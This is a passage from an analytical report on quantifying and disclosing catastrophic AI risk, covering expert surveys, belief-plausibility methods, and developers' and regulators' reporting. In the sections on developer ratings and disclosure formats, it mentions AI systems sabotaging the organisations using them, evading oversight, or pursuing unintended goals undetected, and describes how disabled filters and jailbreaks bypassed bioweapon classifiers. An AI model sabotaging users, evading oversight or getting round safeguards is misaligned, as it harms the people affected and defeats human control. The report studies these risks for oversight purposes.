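Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with safeguards, and no risk fell below 5%. The team deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

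The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the mean, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues list 120 experts with knowledge of dangerous capabilities. If all of them rated that risk, the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the mean. For example, the published figures would fit a panel in which 30% of experts answered 60% and everyone else answered 5%. That panel would have a mean of 21.5% but a median of 5%.

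The real answers may not have split so neatly, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed about severity most in the tails. Most experts expected harm around the middle of the scale but differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some thought this risk could turn catastrophic quickly, while others found it implausible with current designs. This disagreement is structural, much like the gap between the developer's model families, and it remained after three rounds of discussion.

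The top level of the scale also has no upper limit, so a $100 billion loss counts the same as human extinction. The survey therefore gives only one point on an exceedance curve. Even that point is imprecise, because the different kinds of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

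The risks also can't simply be added up, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how correlated they are. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance, but if the same events caused all 18, the chance would be only 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring it, since the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the categories also overlap, so an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

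### Earlier surveys and a tournament

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 38% gave the extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%.

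A year earlier, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median alone does not show the fall in the share of very worried researchers.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 forecasters made predictions and then tried to persuade each other. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. Grace and colleagues report the median probabilities they gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100.

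| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

Saeri and colleagues sum up the tournament as "roughly a 3% chance", which matches the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about one-eighth of that. Individual answers varied far more than the group medians, from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

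The superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 short-term tournament questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. These results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower extinction figure because of their record, though they don't show that either group is right about extinction.

### The newest panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys the same panel, known as LEAP, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of the people alive to die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030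 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by 5 for the two later dates and by more than 12 for 2030. To get a single figure for each date, an analyst would also need the probability of each scenario. In the panel's first report, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. This is a forecast of how other people will vote, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" could still think there was no chance of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded its report after critics objected that it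 had presented the 23% as a probability.

The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that year.

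That figure is hard to reconcile with the MIT study, whose experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone. That study's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher, so its experts should have given a lower probability. Some of the conflict comes from definitions, because the MIT scale also counts intangible harm and harm that builds up gradually. Comparing a mean with a median could explain much of the rest. A developer could therefore change its estimate a great deal just by taking its inputs from one survey instead of the other.

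### Errors in small probabilities

The answer form can cause errors. Suppose that 90 experts believe the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and 10 believe it is 1%. The mean is about 0.11%. If the form accepts only whole percentages and the 90 round up to 1%, the mean becomes 1%, about nine times the correct value. If they round down to zero, the mean is nearly right at 0.1%, but the median is zero.

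Careless answers also matter more when the true figure is small. If two of the 100 experts misread the question and answer 50%, they raise the mean from 0.11% to about 1.1%, while the median barely changes. But an analyst can't just delete high answers, because some people do believe the chance is 50%.

One remedy is to ask for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of a percentage. The tournament's organisers compared the two formats in a separate survey of the public and were surprised by how much the answers differed. One member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but testing the experts directly would provide better evidence. Odds can also bias answers, since an example such as "1 in a million" can pull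 them down, just as a percentage scale can push them up.

Surveys can also test the effect of wording by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the 2023 survey's methods explains that researchers received one of three versions of a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The medians were all 5% or 10%, which suggests that the wording had only a modest effect, at least when people answered in percentages.

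The answers were not fully consistent. When asked about any AI-caused extinction or loss of power, 47% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, but 51% did when the question covered only cases where people had failed to control AI, even though the narrower event cannot be more likely. The gap is small enough to be random variation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the broader question, compared with the 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes in the same survey. One possible reason is that the 9% question required respondents to make the probabilities of five outcomes add up to 100%, which left less room for a high answer to any one of them.

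Wording had much larger effects on forecasts of dates. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, and the same chance of doing so at every *occupation* by 2116. For the question about tasks, those who named a year for a given probability expected a 50% chance in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The results of a loss-of-control model that uses such dates will also depend on how the question was framed.

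Estimates depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. An audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the 2023 extinction question. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, though advances in AI since 2023 may also have raised the figure. At a 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of power by 2100. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels they could track, and only 163 completed the survey. They acknowledge that their volunteers may be more concerned than other experts.

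According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), repeated surveys of the same panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. They can't correct for an unrepresentative panel.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Even with better questions, each expert would still give a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that this number conflates how likely a catastrophe is with how strong the evidence for it is and whether the evidence rules it out.

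Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, or 17%. Up to four faces could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If the hidden faces have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

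An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form. It becomes a triplet $[C, N, I]$, where $C$ is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, $N$ is certainty that it won't, and $I$ is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and for the die they are $[1/6, 2/6, 3/6]$. Then

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = 1 - N = C + I, \qquad p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

The formula for $p$ does not include $I$, so very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. For example, $[0.25, 0.75, 0]$ and $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$ both give 25%. An expert with the first triplet knows all there is to know and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing. A government might reasonably pay for more research in the second case but not in the first.

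When ignorance is that high, though, the probability depends on two tiny numbers. Changing the second triplet to $[0.003, 0.001, 0.996]$ raises $p$ from 25% to 75%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give about 50% for both versions. An analyst who converts a triplet into a probability should therefore say how.

Lohn applies the idea to a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. Lohn uses 25% and 0.1% for the two groups and shows that both could hold the same Belief.

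| Group | Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |

With these triplets, the groups would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much is unknown. But Lohn chose the triplets to illustrate this possibility, and nobody asked the participants for theirs. He thinks the groups' real Beliefs probably differed. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

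### Combining two experts

Suppose that expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If neither declares any ignorance, their triplets are $[0.15, 0.85, 0]$ and $[0.20, 0.80, 0]$. Lohn combines them by multiplying each part of A's triplet by each part of B's:

- Both point to a catastrophe: $0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.03$
- Both point to no catastrophe: $0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$
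- They conflict: $0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.29$

Dempster's rule drops the conflict and rescales the rest, so the Belief is $0.03 / (1 - 0.29)$, or 4.2%. No ignorance remains, so the Plausibility is also 4.2%. Yager's rule instead counts the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is $[0.03, 0.68, 0.29]$, with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

The result changes again if the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% to represent ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe. It also changes if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, multiplies $C$ and $N$ by 0.3, and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

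| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it treats them as independent evidence. When experts assign all their remaining probability to no catastrophe and none to ignorance, any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against a catastrophe. Ten such experts who all said 20% would combine to about 1 in a million. If they assigned the remaining 80% to ignorance instead, they would combine to a Belief of 89%.

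Neither figure would summarize a survey sensibly, because AI experts read the same papers and talk to each other. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, which gives the two 30%-reliable experts a combined Belief of 5.2%, between their separate Beliefs of 4.5% and 6%.

### Sets of probabilities and probability boxes

A simpler way to avoid a single figure is to keep every probability that the evidence allows. The die's three hidden faces could have zero to three stars, so the probabilities run from 1/6 to 4/6, the same range as Belief and Plausibility. For the two experts, they would run from 15% to 20%. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is outside that range, and Yager's rule gives a much wider range of 3% to 32%. Lohn therefore warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability.

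The developer's estimates range from 0.01% to 10% a year. The range doesn't depend on weights, so adding more copies of the attack-chain model can't lower the top figure. But without weights, experience also changes the range very little. Ten years without a catastrophe would more than halve the developer's equal-weight average but leave the range unchanged, because that wouldn't rule out any of the three models. The developer would also need a rule for making decisions with a range that wide.

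A probability box applies the same idea to a whole exceedance curve, giving a lower and an upper bound on the probability of exceeding each level of harm. Suppose the curves for the invented systems A and B were rival estimates for one system.

| Harm greater than | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 46% |
| $500 million | 1% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0 | 0.03% |
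| $500 billion | 0 | 0.005% |

The probability box keeps the trillion-dollar scenario, which a median or a narrow average might lose. It also shows that the models give the same probability at $5 billion and different probabilities above and below it. But it loses the link between the points on each curve. Both models have an expected loss of $100 million a year, while the lower edge of the box has one of $28 million and the upper edge $172 million, figures that neither model produces. An analyst who publishes a probability box should therefore publish the original curves as well.

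### Objections to Belief and Plausibility

The most obvious problem is that the combination rules conflict. The combined Belief of Lohn's two experts can be anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule and on what their answers mean. The rules can also give absurd results. Suppose one analyst is 99% sure that the next AI catastrophe will come from misuse, another is 99% sure that it will be an accident, and each gives the remaining 1% to loss of control. Dempster's rule then makes loss of control certain, because it is the only cause that both analysts consider possible. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh became known for examples of this kind.

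Lohn calls the conflicting results an important shortcoming. He says the right rule depends on whether the sources are independent and why they disagree, and that analysts of AI risk have paid too little attention to both questions. Yager's rule also avoids the absurd result, because it would turn nearly all of that conflict into ignorance. With ordinary probabilities, the developer's average also depends on the choice of pooling rule, so the approach isn't uniquely arbitrary, but this gives no reason to prefer it.

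Plausibility may also be too high to be of much use. Almost any new technology has a Plausibility of catastrophe near 100% until somebody finds evidence against it, so decision-makers can't use it to tell which technology to worry about. Lohn replies that an alarmingly high Plausibility could motivate stronger policy, but if every untested system scores close to 100%, people may learn to ignore it. $N$, the evidence against catastrophe, is probably more useful, because a developer can raise it with good tests. If a regulator looked only at Belief, a developer could keep that figure low by not looking for evidence of danger.

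Bayesians can reasonably ask why ranges are necessary when a probability distribution can already express ignorance. Two analysts might both put the chance of a failure at 25%, one after seeing 4 relevant cases and the other after seeing 1,000. Their distributions would have the same mean, but the first would be much wider. If the next case is a failure, the first analyst's estimate could rise to 40%, while the second's would hardly change. The distributions therefore show how much each analyst has left to learn, and Bayes' theorem gives one consistent way to update them.

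Lohn accepts that distributions are simple, familiar and better than single figures, but objects that analysts must choose a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. This objection is serious for the tail, where the choice of shape can matter more than the data. But a triplet for a yes-or-no event doesn't describe the size of the harm, so it doesn't solve that problem. An expert who can't justify a distribution may also find it just as hard to justify three numbers that add up to 1.

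Lohn concedes that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of any expert's probability. Experts have had less practice with them, so the numbers could even be less accurate than probabilities. He says the method's main purpose is to communicate risk better, and he had not yet seen anyone apply it to AI risk. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. The next Delphi study or LEAP survey could easily include both questions. The answers might show whether experts who say 0.1% have found reasons for safety that the others lack, or have treated missing evidence as reassuring.

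## How AI developers and regulators report severe outcomes

AI developers mostly rate the risk from their own systems in words, unlike experts in surveys, who give numbers. Readers therefore have to guess what probability "low" means. Anthropic's long reports on catastrophic risk, for example, contain many more numbers about what its Claude systems can do than about how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe.

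### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the company must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify the overall risk. The policy doesn't require a probability or set a numerical threshold for a catastrophe, which it describes as the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. When Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk", but it gave its first conclusions in words.

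Those verdicts are in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The company published a second report in August, which thezvi reviews section by section in a blog post, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sabotage the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI systems automate research and speed it up dangerously | Very low | Low |
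| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade |

As thezvi points out, nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low" and "low". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, does define "very unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 1%. But a scale like that is too coarse for catastrophes, because all three of the example developer's estimates, from 0.01% to 10% a year, would count as "very unlikely".

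The February report includes some likelihood figures, but readers can't convert them into a probability of catastrophe. For sabotage, Anthropic focuses on cases that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. That is a relative increase, and the report gives no starting value. A 50% increase would add 0.05 percentage points to a starting chance of 0.1%, but 5 points to a starting chance of 10%.

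On the risk from automated research, Anthropic wrote that it did "not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It thought lasting shifts in world power were at least plausible once AI could do nearly all research, and it rated the current risk as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do that. The statement is candid, but it doesn't show whether the staff had a minor disagreement, such as 1% versus 3%, or could have had a structural one, such as 0.1% versus 30%.

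The evidence for that rating was also mixed. None of 16 technical staff thought the system could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But the system scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have led Anthropic to rule out that level of ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its verdict.

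### Why the ratings rose in August

Anthropic raised its risk estimate for known chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its safeguards. Its more capable systems use classifiers, filters that block answers that could help someone make such a weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test the systems' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious conversations.

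Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but concluded there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

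The estimate rose mainly to account for what else Anthropic might have missed. That is a good reason to raise it, and the adjustment resembles the error term that Ord and colleagues recommend adding to any safety argument. But Anthropic didn't say how large the adjustment was, so a reader can't tell whether it doubled the estimate or multiplied it by 100.

Anthropic's February analysis was wrong because it left out the contractor platforms. Anthropic had estimated that a "universal jailbreak", a publicly known trick for getting round the filters on many questions, would be available on at most 1 day in every 5 to 10. But tens of thousands of contractors did not need a jailbreak to get round the filters, and a better estimate of how often jailbreaks appear would not have revealed this. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low.

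The rating for sabotage, which the August report calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, rose for a different reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. It also let a Claude system with access to internal documents review the draft. That review, which Anthropic published, disclosed a dispute that readers would not otherwise have known about. The decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

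The argument behind the rating has a mathematical form. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines the risk as expected harm and splits the main part of it into three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown kind that appears across many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular ones. For each kind $k$, it multiplies three factors:

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, h_k\, u_k$$

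Here $p_k$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $h_k$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_k$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives its ratings in words. It rates the unknown, widespread kind of misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent its harm, but none of its eight main claims includes the size of that harm. If $p$ were 1% and $u$ were 30%, the expected harm would be 3,000 deaths for an event that could kill a million people and 3 million deaths for one that could kill a billion.

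Verbal risk ratings are also hard to combine. One of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. As thezvi points out, the total risk includes this one, so it can't be very low. Many of the claims also depend on the first, that the systems are unlikely to have strong abilities to evade oversight, and several would fail if it were false. A reader who treated the eight claims as independent reasons for confidence would make the same mistake as an analyst who multiplies the probabilities of steps that share a cause.

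Outside reviewers can see more than the public, but the terms of their reviews vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data. Although METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, it considered it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not.

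### A numerical range for new weapons

The August report is more specific about new biological and chemical weapons. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic put the chance that a given group would attempt to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use or accidentally release the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall range runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends match a world with about ten such groups:

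$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = \tfrac{1}{20{,}000}, \qquad 10 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = \tfrac{1}{50}$$

A numerical estimate with stated inputs is much more useful than a one-word description of the risk, because a reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate. For example, thezvi considers 5% to 20% far too low for the last step, especially for accidental release, and doubling that probability would double the result.

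The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and the choice of a central figure matters almost as much as it did for the three model families. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000 per decade, but the ordinary average of the two ends is 1 in 100. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The February report cites an estimate that the pandemic cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. At ten times that amount, the expected loss would be about $700 million to $276 billion a year.

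The range also excludes uncertainty about whether the three-step chain is the right model. The chain covers only groups with substantial resources. If AI let much smaller groups make such weapons, the number of groups would rise, and the true figure could exceed the upper end of 1 in 50.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for this risk between the two reports. In February, it asked whether its systems could "significantly help" such groups and concluded that they could not. By August, it asked whether they could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its systems might now give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be justified, but a reader who saw only "threshold not met" in both reports would have missed an increase in the danger. A developer that changes a threshold should also report the result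 under the old one at least once.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organize their reporting by capability level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improving AI. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A system with "High" capability could make existing ways to cause such harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ways. OpenAI publishes its findings in the system card that accompanies a release.

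When OpenAI is unsure whether a system has reached the higher level, the framework allows it to treat the system as if it had. OpenAI did this for biology when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but the public cannot tell from it whether OpenAI thought there was a 10% or a 60% chance that the system had the dangerous ability, or how likely anyone was to use that ability.

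Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Some of these levels are defined partly by additional expected harm "at severe scale", which depends on probability, but the published result is whether a system has reached the level. The company also sets alert thresholds below the levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 without reaching the level itself. The thresholds give readers some warning, but they also measure the system's ability rather than the harm.

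Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework calls for a yearly probability of harm. Anthropic comes closer in its reports, where it tries to combine capabilities, safeguards and attackers into one judgement. OpenAI's framework is clearer about severity because it gives a rough scale for the harm it covers.

The difference in thresholds would matter even if all three companies published probabilities. The developer of the hypothetical system A could truthfully report a yearly "catastrophic risk" of 0.1% using a $1 billion threshold, or 0.005% using a $500 billion threshold.

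### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, but none requires developers to publish a numerical probability.

| Rules | Threshold of harm | Likelihood | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No single number | Developers estimate probability and severity, in words or numbers | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
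| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, after amendments | The same, after amendments | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closest to requiring a risk model. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They can express the result as a probability distribution, a matrix, or a single word such as "moderate". They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk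 is acceptable. Developers send the full reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new system. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risk from systems they use internally. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk applies to a single incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a system evading its developer's control. A slow loss of control with no single incident might therefore fall outside the definition, although it could be far worse than an incident the law covers.

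New York's legislature originally set the RAISE Act's threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, amendments brought it close to California's law. This simplifies compliance, but neither state's threshold distinguishes an incident that kills 60 people from one that kills 60 million. A low threshold is useful for deciding who must report, but showing severe outcomes also requires at least one or two higher thresholds.

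### Formats that keep severe outcomes visible

An exceedance curve includes those higher thresholds. The analyst can draw a central curve with a band around it, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile, to show the uncertainty at each level of harm. On a linear vertical axis 20 centimetres high, with 10% at the top, system A's 0.005% chance of a loss above $500 billion would appear only a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. A logarithmic axis would make it easy to see, but readers who aren't used to such axes may overestimate it.

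A band that ends at the 95th percentile can leave out a whole model family, such as a loss-of-control model with a weight of 4%. Drawing a separate curve for each family, labeled with its weight, avoids this.

Engineers who assess dams, chemical plants and reactors often use a frequency-fatality chart, or F-N curve, an exceedance curve that shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Deaths are easier to compare across industries than dollars, but the chart leaves out all other harm. The executive summary of the *Reactor Safety Study* included F-N curves that made 100 reactors look about as dangerous as meteorites. These curves counted deaths soon after an accident but omitted later deaths from cancer, which could be far more numerous. For AI, an F-N curve would omit a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody.

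Analysts who don't trust a precise curve can use bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place the severity and likelihood of each scenario in bands that span orders of magnitude. It is much easier to judge whether a catastrophe's probability is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 than to choose between 0.10% and 0.12%. The bands extend to very small probabilities and very large harms, so severe scenarios have their own bands.

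Sorting scenarios into bands of likelihood and severity can make the less serious of two scenarios look worse when they fall near a band's edge. Suppose one scenario has a 0.9% chance of costing $9 billion and another has a 1.1% chance of costing $1.1 billion. If the bands change at 1% and $10 billion, both scenarios fall in the same severity band, but the second falls in a higher likelihood band and would look worse, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of the first's. Rating scenarios separately can also understate their combined risk. If twenty unrelated scenarios each have a probability of 0.06%, the probability that at least one occurs is about 1.2%, which belongs in a higher band than any of them. An assessor who rates scenarios one at a time should therefore rate the total too.

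The last format, the storyline, has no probability. IPCC scientists write one for an outcome they can neither rule out nor quantify, giving a physically plausible account of how it could happen. In its 2021 report, *The Physical Science Basis*, the panel projected that the sea would probably rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 with very high emissions. Ice sheets might also collapse through poorly understood processes. The panel described this possibility separately from the main range, with a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150, and stated that it had low confidence in those figures.

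A coastal planner can use such a storyline to ask whether a sea wall could be raised later. Developers could write similar storylines for loss of control, describing how a system might escape correction and which safeguards would have to fail. Carpenter and colleagues' scenarios serve a similar purpose, but underwriters then give them probabilities. Readers can't use a storyline without a probability in an expected-loss calculation, so they may make the mistake of ignoring it or the equal mistake of treating it as a forecast. Storylines also cover only outcomes that someone has thought of.

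### A short model disclosure

No single format is enough, but a developer could combine the useful parts of several on one page. For the invented developer with three model families, the disclosure might look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Event | Our systems cause a catastrophe, by any route, in the coming year. A catastrophe means several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. |
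| Attack-chain model | 0.01% |
| Incident-extrapolation model | 0.1% |
| Loss-of-control model | 10% |
| Combined estimate | About 3%, from a linear pool with equal weights. We chose the rule and weights before we saw the results. |
| Other weights and rules | A 5% weight on the loss-of-control model gives about 0.6%, and a 50% weight gives 5%. A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 0.2%. |
| Assumption behind the gap | The loss-of-control model allows for a system that pursues goals we did not intend while our safeguards miss it. The attack-chain model has no such route. |
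| Not modelled | Routes outside all three families, several developers' systems failing together, and how far the harm might go beyond the threshold. |
| If all three models are wrong | A 10% chance of this, with a 5% yearly risk in that case, would raise the combined estimate from 3.4% to 3.5%. |

A regulator who trusts the loss-of-control model less can lower its weight and quickly recalculate the estimate. A regulator who wants to reduce the disagreement knows to ask about unintended goals and the safeguards against them, rather than the number of cybercriminals. With only the word "low" or only the 3% figure, a regulator could do neither.

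The disclosure still has no exceedance curve, because the three models give only the probability of crossing one threshold. The developer should say so, as the table does, and add a storyline for the worst outcome rather than invent a curve.

### Objections to publishing the numbers

Critics could fairly object that a figure such as 3% looks like a measurement when it is mostly judgement. Rounding helps a little, and so does placing the three results above the average. Using words instead of numbers doesn't remove the problem. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an American intelligence report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate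 Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports that readers understood the panel's terms better when a numerical range appeared next to each one. These results support publishing ranges with words, although they don't show that the ranges would be right.

Numbers can also be quoted without their context. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* put one researcher's personal estimate in its headline. The researcher was talking about AI in general, whereas the company's rating of "low" covers Anthropic's systems as they were in July 2026, but a reader might think the two contradict each other. A disclosure that included a 3% figure would probably produce similar headlines, few of which would mention the linear pool.

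Vague words don't prevent alarm, which is harmful if it leads to bad policy. The change from "very low" to "low" also made headlines, although Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. A published range might have caused less alarm, since readers could have seen how small the change was. If the risk is around 3% a year, some alarm would be appropriate.

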